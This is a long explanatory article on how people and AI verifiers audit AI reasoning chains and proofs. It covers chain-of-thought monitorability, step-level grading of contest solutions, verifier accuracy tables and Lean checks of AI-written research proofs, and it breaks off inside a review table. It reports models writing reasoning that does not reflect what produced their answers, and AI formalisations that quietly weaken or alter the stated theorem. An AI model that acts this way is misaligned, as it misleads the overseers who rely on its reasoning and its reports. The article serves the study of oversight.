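# Human Auditing of AI Reasoning Chains and the Problem of Covering Every Decision Branch

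## Reasoning chains, steps and branches

A reasoning chain, also called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, is the text that an AI language model writes after it receives a task and before it gives an answer or takes an action. People read these chains because the final answer may not show whether the model made a mistake, or where. In a step-level audit, reviewers judge each step separately instead of judging only the final answer. However, each chain records only one run. The same model may write a different chain and reach a different decision the next time it is given the same task, and nobody can read every chain it might have written.

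### How a model writes a chain

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. Both the reasoning chain and the answer are produced this way. For example, a model reviewing a loan application might have just written "The applicant's overtime pay is". The next word might be "regular" with probability 0.9 and "uncertain" with probability 0.1. Everything after that word depends on it, so a single draw can change the loan decision.

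Developers can turn the randomness down. At a setting called temperature zero, the program always takes the likeliest token, so in theory every run should be the same. But commercial services still return differing outputs at that setting, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The main cause, according to a passage from the piece quoted by Willison (2025), is that the load on the server varies, which changes how many requests it computes together. An auditor who reruns a case may therefore get a different chain.

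The chain is also part of the model's computation. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, in which information passes upward through a stack of layers while the model computes a token. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only as written tokens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any long enough sequence of dependent thoughts has to pass through the chain, which serves as the model's working memory. This argument applies to hard tasks. On easier ones, a model can reach its answer internally and write down something else, or nothing, and even on hard ones some of the relevant reasoning may never appear in the text. How much of it appears is also changing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a paper on training models to write more informative chains, notes that recent models can do more without a written chain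 than earlier ones could. The paper also distinguishes three ways in which reading a chain can fail: the text may omit what a reader needs to predict the model's behaviour, it may contain the information in a form that nobody can follow, or it may be clear and the reader may still misinterpret it.

When a model works as an agent, it also uses tools such as a web search or a database query. Its trajectory is the full record of the run, including the reasoning, the tool calls and their results. In a small example from a developer guide by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model reasons briefly and calls a weather function, the function returns "20°C, sunny", and the model writes its reply. The weather data did not come from the model, so an auditor who finds the reply wrong has to check whether the error came from the reasoning or the weather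 service. Trajectories can be long. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens in one response, and its models can reason again between tool calls.

Many readers never see the original reasoning text. Anthropic states in *Thinking* that the visible text is a summary written by a different model, that most of its recent models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it, and that no setting returns the raw chain. OpenAI also withholds the raw text of its hosted models and offers a summary on request, as does Google, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Raw chains are available from models with downloadable weights. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives instructions for handling the unedited chains of its open models, and *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek,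 Qwen and Mistral as providers that returned raw reasoning in March 2026. When an auditor finds a gap in a summarised argument, the gap may be in the model's reasoning, or the summariser may have dropped a sentence.

### Three questions about one decision

Take an invented case. A bank lends only if an applicant's monthly debt payments, including the new loan, come to at most 40% of monthly income. A model reviews an application and writes:

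1. The applicant earns $4,000 a month, including $1,000 of regular overtime.
2. Existing debts cost $900 a month, and the new loan would add $500.
3. That makes $1,400 a month, or 35% of income.
4. The bank's limit is 40%.
5. The application meets the limit, so approve it.

An auditor can ask whether each step is valid. Here the figures match the file, the arithmetic is right and the conclusion follows, so the chain passes. Checking only the final answer can miss wrong steps in a chain that still reaches the correct answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people mark the steps of correctly answered school mathematics problems. At least one step was wrong in 14.0% of these solutions from the best earlier system they compared against, and in 3.4% from their own best system. The raters did not always agree, and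 the 3.4% figure falls to 0 if both had to object to a step and rises to 6.8% if one objection was enough.

An auditor can also test whether the step helped to produce the answer, by changing "35%" in step 3 to "55%" and letting the model continue from there. If the model still approves the loan, the decision probably did not depend on that number, and something the chain never mentions (say, that the applicant already banks there) may have determined it. Faithfulness is the extent to which the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer, so the chain would then be valid but unfaithful. Korbak and colleagues list this kind of alteration among the ways to measure whether a chain has any causal effect. The test can mislead, because a model may correct the altered figure without mentioning it. A chain can also be faithful but invalid. For example, the model might misread $900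 as $1,900, arrive at 60% and refuse the loan, then approve it once someone corrects the figure. The refusal depended on step 2 even though that step was wrong.

The system could also have reached a different decision. In about ten of every hundred runs on the same application, the model calls the overtime uncertain, counts only $3,000 of income, gets a ratio of 47% and refuses. The approving chain above is still valid, and its steps may all have mattered. But the applicant's result depended on one randomly sampled word, and a reviewer could not learn this from the five steps, however carefully they read them.

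### What makes a step correct

A step is the unit an auditor chooses to judge, usually a sentence or short passage. Chen and colleagues, for example, split chains at sentence boundaries. The 13 chains on which they tested their error detector contained 28 to 154 statements each.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme for judging each step after a chain has been divided into steps, along with a dataset called REVEAL. The annotator first decides whether the step is relevant to the question; an irrelevant step does not make the chain wrong. The annotator then classifies the step by type. An attribution step introduces a fact that needs checking against an outside source, which may fully support, partly support, contradict or fail to support it. A logical step draws an inference, which is correct if it follows from the previous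 steps. Some steps do both. The chain as a whole is correct only if every step is correct.

In the loan case, steps 1, 2 and 4 bring in facts from the file and the bank's rules, while steps 3 and 5 are inferences. The scheme separates factual errors from errors of inference. If the model misreads the debts as $1,900 and then calculates correctly, step 2 contradicts its source but step 3 is still logically correct. If the model gets the division in step 3 wrong, the scheme leaves the logical correctness of step 5 undefined, because nobody can say what would properly follow from a faulty inference. This works well for short chains like those in REVEAL, which averaged 3.4 steps. It works less well for long chains in which a model makes a mistake, notices it and starts again, or in which many sentences ("Let us consider this approach") contain no checkable claim.

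Jacovi and colleagues applied the scheme to answers from three language models on questions that needed both general knowledge and inference. Of the 1,002 chains on which annotators agreed well enough, 77.3% had a step that the evidence did not fully support, and 18.5% had a logically incorrect step. The first figure overstates how often the models were wrong, since annotators saw at most three retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs per claim. The researchers checked 40 of the unsupported steps and found that 19 were false and 21 were true.

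Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected 9,856 human step labels on 1,560 solutions in 2022. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpenAI's much larger PRM800K dataset, for which people marked steps as positive, negative or neutral. It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The labels were meant to train a verifier, a model that judges steps automatically, so labellers mostly saw solutions with wrong final answers that the current verifier had rated highly. For nearly all of the data, they stopped at the first wrong step. The labels therefore contain very little information about what happens after a mistake, and the share of bad solutions cannot be used to estimate how often the model that wrote them erred.

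### Three meanings of "branch"

A branch is one of the ways the system could continue from a given point. People use the word for three things that require different methods.

Some branches are written out in the chain. For example, the model might write, "If the overtime were uncertain, only $3,000 would count, but the payslips show it every month." An auditor can check that reasoning by reading it, though this gets harder as a chain keeps returning to earlier steps. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and four said they could not trace premises to conclusions in an example chain. An auditor also cannot tell from a written alternative how often the model would choose it on another run.

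Other branches are continuations that the model could have sampled but did not, such as the runs in which it calls the overtime uncertain. These do not appear in the chain, so to find them the auditor has to resample, letting the model continue many times from the same point and seeing how the outcomes are distributed.

The remaining kind of branch is reached only when something outside the model changes. If a credit check returns another $400 a month of debt, the ratio becomes 45% and the right decision is to refuse. Resampling with the original credit record will never show how the model handles that case, so someone has to change the input or the tool result. A decision path is a complete sequence of choices from input to outcome, and each additional choice point multiplies the number of paths.

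### Measuring an audit

Suppose a chain has 100 steps, of which 20 are wrong. A reader marks 23 steps as wrong and is right about 15 of them.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the wrong steps that the reader marks | 15 / 20 = 75% |
| False alarm rate | Share of the correct steps that the reader marks as wrong | 8 / 80 = 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the shares of wrong and of correct steps judged rightly | (75% + 90%) / 2 = 82.5% |
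| AUROC | Chance that a wrong step gets a higher suspicion score than a correct one | 1,440 / 1,600 = 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement between two readers beyond what chance would give | (0.87 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662) = 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is useful because a reader can score high on plain accuracy without finding any errors. This reader judged 87 of the 100 steps correctly, but someone who marked no steps as wrong would have judged 80 correctly. That person's balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

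The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) applies when a reader or a program gives each step a score instead of a verdict. Pairing each of the 20 wrong steps with each of the 80 correct ones makes 1,600 pairs. If the wrong step has the higher score in 1,440 of them, the AUROC is 0.90 (a tie counts as half). A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, so a reader or program with a high AUROC can still raise far too many alarms if the threshold is badly set.

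Kappa compares two readers, so this example treats the 20 "wrong" labels as a second reader's judgments instead of an answer key. The two readers agree on 87 steps. One marks 23% of steps as wrong and the other 20%, and two people marking at random at those rates would agree 66.2% of the time (0.23 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.80). Kappa is the agreement above that chance level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

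Agreement between annotators matters because measuring recall and false alarm rates requires knowing which steps are wrong. On REVEAL, with five annotators per chain, Jacovi and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two annotators) of 0.49 for attribution steps and 0.46 for logical steps. They set aside 18% of the chains because at least one step had no label that three of the five annotators agreed on. Agreement can be especially low for reasoning steps. In an audit of machine-made labels for a system that searches for information and then answers, *PRO-Step* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 for answer steps, 0.52 for search steps and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether the text added anything new and useful. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit, so their kappa is a rough estimate.

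## Experts marking every step of AI contest solutions

Contest mathematics is well suited to testing audits by hand because specialists can usually settle whether an argument holds, and a proof earns full marks only if every step is correct. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematically trained annotators mark all 1,860 steps of 200 AI-written solutions, which took more than 500 hours. The researchers also gave the same steps to 29 AI verifiers, so the results show how far those verifiers could have replaced the annotators.

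### How the annotators worked

Researchers at Salesforce collected 80 problems from ten recent contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam competition for undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, without web search or code. The researchers dropped unsuitable responses, such as those with only a few very dense steps, and kept 200. Nearly four-fifths of these answered open-ended questions, where a reader cannot just compare the result with an answer key. As prompted, the models divided their solutions into steps, about nine per solution. The annotators marked these finished solutions, which are much tidier than the reasoning chains that models write beforehand.

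Turing, which supplies expert annotators, provided 52 people, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They had the official solution as an example of one valid approach, and they could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. After the first grading, each solution went through three rounds of review.

Grading took 90 minutes per solution on average and review another 63, with a maximum of four hours. Together they took about two and a half hours per solution, or 16 minutes per step, of which review took roughly 7. At a hypothetical rate of $50 an hour, the 500 hours of expert time would cost $25,000, or $125 per solution and about $13 per step.

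### What counts as a correct step

Under the instructions, a correct step contains no calculation errors and follows from the problem or from earlier correct steps. If the step uses a theorem, the annotator must check that the theorem's conditions hold and that the step states and applies its conclusion properly. Suppose a proof says that a continuous function on some interval has a maximum "by the extreme value theorem". The theorem requires the interval to include its endpoints. If this interval does not, the step is wrong, even if the function does have a maximum.

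Models often shorten a proof by writing that a second case is similar to the first. The instructions do not forbid this, but the annotator must work out whether the first argument also holds for the second case, which can take as long as checking a page of algebra.

In a step-level audit, a missing case leaves no text to mark as wrong, so the annotators mark the step that draws the conclusion. In one solution to a problem from the 2024 IMO shortlist, Claude Sonnet 4 had to handle every number that is not an even integer, but it handled only numbers made up of an odd integer plus a fraction of at least 2/3. The annotators noticed that this omits, among others, numbers made up of an even integer plus a fraction below 1/3, such as 0.2. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight AI verifier, accepted the step.

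A step that rests on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong. In the example from the instructions, one step claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and the next adds 5 to get 8. The second addition is right, but the annotator marks both steps as wrong. Jacovi and colleagues' scheme would leave the logical correctness of the second step undefined. The stricter rule suits contests, where the aim is to decide whether the proof is valid, but it makes the number of errors hard to interpret. A single slip in step 3 of a nine-step solution can produce seven wrong steps, so the 780 steps that the annotators marked as wrong are not 780 separate mistakes. Someone who wants to repair a solution mainly needs to know where the first mistake is, and in these solutions it tended to come after a few correct steps.

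### From single steps to whole solutions

The annotators marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps, or 58%, as correct. The detection rates that Pandit and colleagues report imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions, or 21%, were correct from beginning to end. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no wrong step.

Errors cluster in some solutions, which go wrong early and stay wrong, partly because of the rule about earlier mistakes, while other solutions are right throughout. As a result, 42 of the 200 solutions were flawless, far more than if errors were independent. If each of nine steps were correct with probability 0.58, independently of the others, a solution would be flawless with probability 0.58⁹, or 0.7%, which is one or two solutions in 200. The share of correct steps is therefore a poor guide to the share of correct solutions unless one also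 knows how the errors are distributed.

A reader's own errors accumulate in a similar way. Suppose a reader judges each step correctly 95% of the time, whether the step is right or wrong, and errors on different steps are independent.

| | 9 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that every judgment is right | 0.95⁹ = 63% | 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6% |
| Expected number of misjudged steps | 0.45 | 5 |
| Accuracy per step needed for a 95% chance of no misjudgment | 99.4% | 99.95% |

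If the reader rejects any solution that seems to contain a wrong step, false alarms are the main problem. The reader would reject 37% of flawless nine-step solutions and more than 99% of flawless hundred-step ones. Bad solutions would rarely get through. When one of nine steps is wrong, the reader flags at least one step 97% of the time, though the flagged step may be a correct one. Since the reader rejects almost every hundred-step solution, whether or not it is flawed, a rejection at that length is almost no evidence of an error.

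The independence assumption matters a great deal because a reader who misunderstands a problem may misjudge many steps at once, then judge every step of the next solution correctly. In the extreme case, where all judgments on a chain are right or wrong together, the chance of a perfect record is 95% at any length. Real readers fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Clustered errors are also harder to remove by rereading, since the same person is likely to repeat the misunderstanding, which is a good reason to have other people do the review.

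### How far experts agree

The calculation above treats the right verdict on each step as known. In practice it comes from other experts, who do not always agree.

In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to write research-level problems and to grade AI-written proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution). Graders also answered eight yes-or-no questions about each proof, including whether its end result was correct and whether it contained incorrect logic. To test reliability, several people independently graded answers to 18 of the problems, which gave 144 pairwise comparisons. Graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained incorrect logic. On overall progress, they gave the same score in 56.2% of comparisons and came within one point in 89.6%, with a kappa of 0.40.

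Some of the 66.7% agreement is due to chance. If two graders each found incorrect logic in 40% of proofs, for example, chance alone would produce 52% agreement, and the kappa would be only about 0.31. The 144 comparisons also come from just 18 questions, so all these figures are rough.

When Schmitt and colleagues looked into the discrepancies between graders, they found that the second grader sometimes did not know a theorem the model cited, and so marked a valid proof as wrong. This should be rarer in the main results, because the person who wrote a problem normally grades the answers to it, but most audits have no such person available. It is also easy to accept an invalid proof. Models often introduced just one false assumption, presented it confidently as a "well-known result", and reasoned correctly from there. Different models sometimes took the same false shortcut independently, so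 agreement between models is not strong evidence that a step is right.

Experts agreed more often on a simpler task. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. All the judges had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. About 84% of the problems were at high-school level. The guidelines specified which omissions were acceptable, and judges could decline a proof that was outside their expertise or too convoluted. After the first several hundred proofs, they also saw machine-written notes on possible gaps.

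Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904, so *p* ≈ 0.05.

This error rate is 5% per proof, whereas the invented reader's was 5% per step, which would produce far more errors over a whole proof. The estimate may also be too low. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. If an error is subtle enough for one judge to miss, the other is more likely than average to miss it too. When both miss it, they agree on the wrong verdict, and the formula treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

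Other projects resolve disagreements before they publish a grade. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours on over 1,300 university-level proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. Two experts graded each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Their six-point scale distinguishes an oversight, such as an unexplained detail (0.9, a pass), from a small but real error (0.75, a fail). A proof can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the grader treats a gap as an omission or an error. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a similar process for ProofBench, a set of contest proofs graded from 0 to 7. Two experts independently graded more than 40% of the solutions and discussed any difference of more than one point until they reached a consensus. Discussion probably improves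 the grades, but someone who sees only the final grade cannot tell whether the experts agreed from the start.

### Marking chains of thousands of tokens

A finished contest solution is short compared with the reasoning behind it. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long chains of thought on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The chains came from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and averaged 4,418 tokens, with the longest at 13,246.

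The researchers decided that individual steps were too numerous, and often too trivial, for people to mark one by one. They split each chain at its blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one subtask. A chain had 16 sections on average and 53 at most. The annotator began by checking that the question made sense and whether the final answer was right, and then recorded four things about each section:

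- whether it introduces a new strategy;
- whether it helps to reach the right answer;
- whether it contains an error and, if so, the number of the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction;
- whether the model reflects on its earlier work there, and whether that reflection is correct.

Each chain had three annotators and two reviewers, and five more people made spot checks across the whole set. The work cost about $15 per chain, or a little under $1 per section.

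Experts took 16 minutes per step to mark the contest solutions. At that rate, a chain of 100 steps would take almost 27 hours. That estimate is probably too high for raw reasoning, in which many sentences are routine. Annotators judged 27% of the sections in DeltaBench redundant and about 68% of the reflections useless, but they had to read those passages to judge them.

He and colleagues used automatic checks to select reasoning chains that were likely to contain errors, so that annotators would not spend time on error-free ones. Because of this selection, the set cannot show how often reasoning chains go wrong.

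### Automatic verifiers on the same steps

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but the contest solutions are in ordinary prose, so the main alternative to a human reader is another language model. Pandit and colleagues tested two kinds. Most were general models prompted to review the solution and give a yes-or-no verdict on each step. The others were process reward models, trained specifically to score each step. The researchers chose a threshold and counted any step that scored below it as wrong. Process reward models often learn to predict whether a step can still lead to the right final answer, which is easier than judging whether the step is sufficiently justified.

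The table shows part of the results, from October 2025. For the last column, the verifier had to name the first wrong step or state that there was none.

| Verifier | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught | Balanced accuracy on steps | Balanced accuracy on first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.4% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 78.1% | 64.0% |
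| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 70.6% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 89.5% | 22.1% | 55.8% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 54.3% | 49.4% |

GPT-5 did best, but it missed 166 of the 780 wrong steps, and 14% of the steps it marked correct were wrong. It was worse at locating errors than at detecting that a solution contained one. Its verdicts on individual steps identified 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but when it had to name the first wrong step directly, it chose the right one in only 99. Having it judge every step and taking the first one it rejected raised its balanced accuracy on this task from 70.6% to 76.7%.

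Weak verifiers failed mostly by approving nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B caught only 79 of the 780 wrong steps. Its plain accuracy was 61%, barely above the 58% that a verifier would get by approving everything. Approval from such a verifier is almost no evidence that a step is correct, but its rare objections are more reliable because it flagged few correct steps.

GPT-5's results also test the independence assumption. It wrongly flagged 5.6% of correct steps. If these false alarms were independent, about 41% of flawless nine-step solutions would contain at least one, but GPT-5 rejected only 6 of the 42 flawless solutions, or 14%. Either its false alarms cluster, or flawless solutions are shorter or easier to judge than the correct parts of flawed ones. In both cases, multiplying per-step error rates overstates how often a verifier rejects a good solution.

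Results from easier material did not carry over. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older benchmark with simpler problems and solutions from weaker models, but 37.3 on the new solutions. This score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on flawed and flawless solutions, so it is low if either rate is low. Giving a verifier more time to reason helped. On the equivalent measure for single steps, the small open model gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting to 70.9 at its highest. A majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments made almost no difference, probably because they tended to miss the same errors.

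In tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, three of four models judged their own proofs less accurately than they judged any other model's, so it is safer to use a verifier that did not write the solution.

Verifiers agree with human judges more closely on some material than on others. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, and on 90.8% with a majority vote over five runs, about as often as two human judges agree. University-level proofs were harder to judge. Gonzalez and colleagues compared seven AI judges with their experts, who passed 67.7% of the proofs. The best judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. GPT-5.2 Pro's overall agreement with the experts works out at about 82%. The high pass mark may explain some of the disagreement, since one small mistake is enough to fail a proof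 and a judge that misses it will pass the proof.

An overall pass rate can hide a judge's errors, because wrongly rejected proofs partly offset wrongly passed ones. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other judge, but it rejected 12.3% of the good proofs and passed 39.6% of the bad ones. Out of 100 proofs, it would pass about 59 of the 68 good ones and 13 of the 32 bad ones, for a total of 72.

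Automatic judging is now very cheap. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (August 2026) reports a test of three inexpensive models on the 435 proofs in ProofBench, which cost $2.74 in total, or about a fifth of a cent per verdict. Google's open-weight Gemma agreed best with the experts' pass-or-fail grades (kappa 0.73), and a DeepSeek model agreed least (0.61). On another set of contest proofs, the same DeepSeek model had agreed best (0.72) and Gemma least (0.60). Anyone choosing between such judges would still need experts to grade a sample of the proofs they want judged.

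## Human review of ten AI research proofs checked by computer

An AI judge that reads ordinary prose can pass a wrong proof. A proof checker can rule this out, but only after someone has translated the argument into a formal language. By 2026, AI models could do this translation for research mathematics. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in fields such as geometry, group theory and quantum complexity, each with a readable manuscript and a proof in the formal language Lean. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote the Lean proofs.

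### How Lean covers every case

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier theorems. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n. Nobody could test every number, but a proof needs only two cases. If n = 2k, then n² + n = 2(2k² + k), and if n = 2k + 1, then n² + n = 2(2k + 1)(k + 1). Lean accepts the theorem only if the proof covers both cases and shows that every whole number falls into one of them. Claude Sonnet 4's contest solution, which left out numbers such as 0.2, could not have passed as a proof of the full statement.

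A checked proof therefore covers every instance of its statement, whereas tests only sample them, as *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) points out. An author can weaken this guarantee by writing "sorry" in place of a missing proof, adding an unproved assumption as an axiom, or using a command that hands part of the checking to compiled code outside the kernel. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a technology company's account of the release, reports that OpenAI's ten main files contain none of these and rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems as written in Lean are proved, and anyone can download the files and repeat the check.

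People still had to check whether those theorems matched the ones in the manuscripts, whether the manuscripts supported what OpenAI had announced, and whether a reader could follow the informal arguments.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

The kernel checks only the proof, so a valid proof may establish something other than what its author meant, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) warns. Mickus and Petkevičius give an example. For any nonnegative numbers a and b, √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2. Suppose an AI model writes this theorem in Lean but requires a and b to be at least 1. Lean will accept a proof, but the theorem no longer covers a = 0.25 and b = 1. A step-level audit would find no error in the proof, because the mistake is in the statement.

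Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Division by zero gives 0 in Lean, with no error message. If a bank encoded its rule as "debt payments divided by income must be at most 0.4", an applicant with debts and no income would have a ratio of 0 and would pass. Number types can also cause mistakes. While Mickus and Petkevičius were observing an AI agent, Lean treated the exponent in 12^(1/7) as whole-number division, which turned 1/7 into 0 and made the whole expression 1 instead of about 1.43.

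The same researchers audited ten linked projects that aimed to prove faster methods of multiplying large integers. The platform marked five as proved. Three established the full claim, while the other two covered only special cases with fixed constants. In the agent session, the model proved 21 theorems that Lean accepted, but none brought the target theorem closer. Only one person audited the statements, so there is no measure of how often a second auditor would have agreed.

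Errors of this kind seem to be common. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a Lean library for research on economics and computation, reports that most of the problems found so far arose in matching Lean statements to the papers. In some cases the Lean version assumed a claim that it was supposed to prove. The library's reviewers see the paper's statement and the Lean version side by side. They also see a translation of the Lean version back into ordinary notation, made by an AI model that has not seen the paper. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a process in which each statement was reviewed separately from its proof, and the affected reviews were reopened whenever a shared statement changed.

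A statement is much easier to check when it uses only standard definitions. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the forum user skybrian quotes a blog post by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a 60-year-old question in algebraic geometry. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version. A 1,076-line file arrived four hours later. In less than five minutes he confirmed that it compiled, that its theorem stated the counterexample, and that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

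This also works for proofs that are too long to read. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 has about 17.4 million lines. At one second per line, reading it would take 200 days without a break. Mickus and Petkevičius report that the reviewers instead compared its statement with the one already in Mathlib and ran independent checkers over the whole proof. Comparator is one tool for such comparisons. It takes a trusted file containing the statement and checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, using only permitted axioms.

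New research often needs definitions that no library contains, and someone has to read those too. The expert reviewers in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) considered definitions the most important part of a Lean project and the part where the AI agent struggled most. Many of their complaints, however, were that the agent's definitions were too narrow to reuse.

OpenAI's release made the comparison fairly manageable. According to noze, it lists twelve main theorems with their names and locations in the Lean files, so a specialist could start with those instead of 249 pages. But the release's stated review status was "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents did the reviewing. Such reviews vary in quality. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved as faithful were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol approved no weakened statements,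 but it recognised only 52.4% of the faithful ones.

### What OpenAI announced

Lean cannot check whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. OpenAI first said the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Mathematicians disputed this within days, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as OpenAI's own.

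The group theory result drew a similar objection. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite piece of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. OpenAI's model constructed a group that is not sofic, which settled whether such groups exist. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest noted that the proof relies on two central results by its researcher Gábor Kun, one of them joint work with Andreas Thom. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge told Scientific American that this earlier work showed the problem had not been at a standstill. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit it in the manuscript, but blamed the company's publicity.

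OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement and said it took responsibility for the correctness of the results. These objections show that a correct proof can come with a misleading description of what it achieved, though they do not cast doubt on the theorems. Only people who knew the earlier papers could have noticed that the description was misleading.

### Whether the informal proof is right

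The manuscript's proof may be wrong even if Lean has verified a statement that exactly matches its theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original equals 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the researchers asked ChatGPT to write the faulty argument in Lean, it used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the resulting proof.

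Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in a later OpenAI result, from September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. One lemma in the manuscript controls m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker and does not confirm the lemma. The researchers do not say the lemma is false, and the main theorem is proved either way. But anyone using the lemma in later work has to check the written argument.

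People can publish written proofs without noticing the errors in them. First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI systems. OpenAI posted its model's attempts at all ten on 14 February 2026, and Scientific American reported that OpenAI's chief scientist gave six of them "a high chance of being correct". By 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five such attempts. The company had also believed that its proof for problem 2 was correct, but the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis convinced it otherwise.

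For the second round, the organisers paid expert graders to spend two days at Harvard reviewing the answers. According to Scientific American, Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI solutions "a painful, thankless task". The graders counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix. In Lean, by contrast, a proof with one missing step does not compile without a placeholder.

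AI-written proofs may be tiring to read partly because they often work through material that a human author would cover by citing a known theorem. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and other foundations, compared with 13% in the human proofs. Proofs averaged 314 words in the standard English translation of Euclid, 375 for GPT-6 Astra, 568 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 702 for Claude Fable 5.1. The study did not test how well people understood the proofs.

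### Eighteen assessments of the ten manuscripts

Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki organised a public review of OpenAI's ten manuscripts and published an account of it in September 2026. Each chapter covers one result. By 27 August they had 18 assessments of individual chapters, with at least one for every chapter. The review uses four verdicts, and the table shows what each would mean for a proof that divides both sides of an equation by x.

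| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error | The reviewer has shown that a claim or step is wrong | x can be 0 at this point, and the conclusion then fails |
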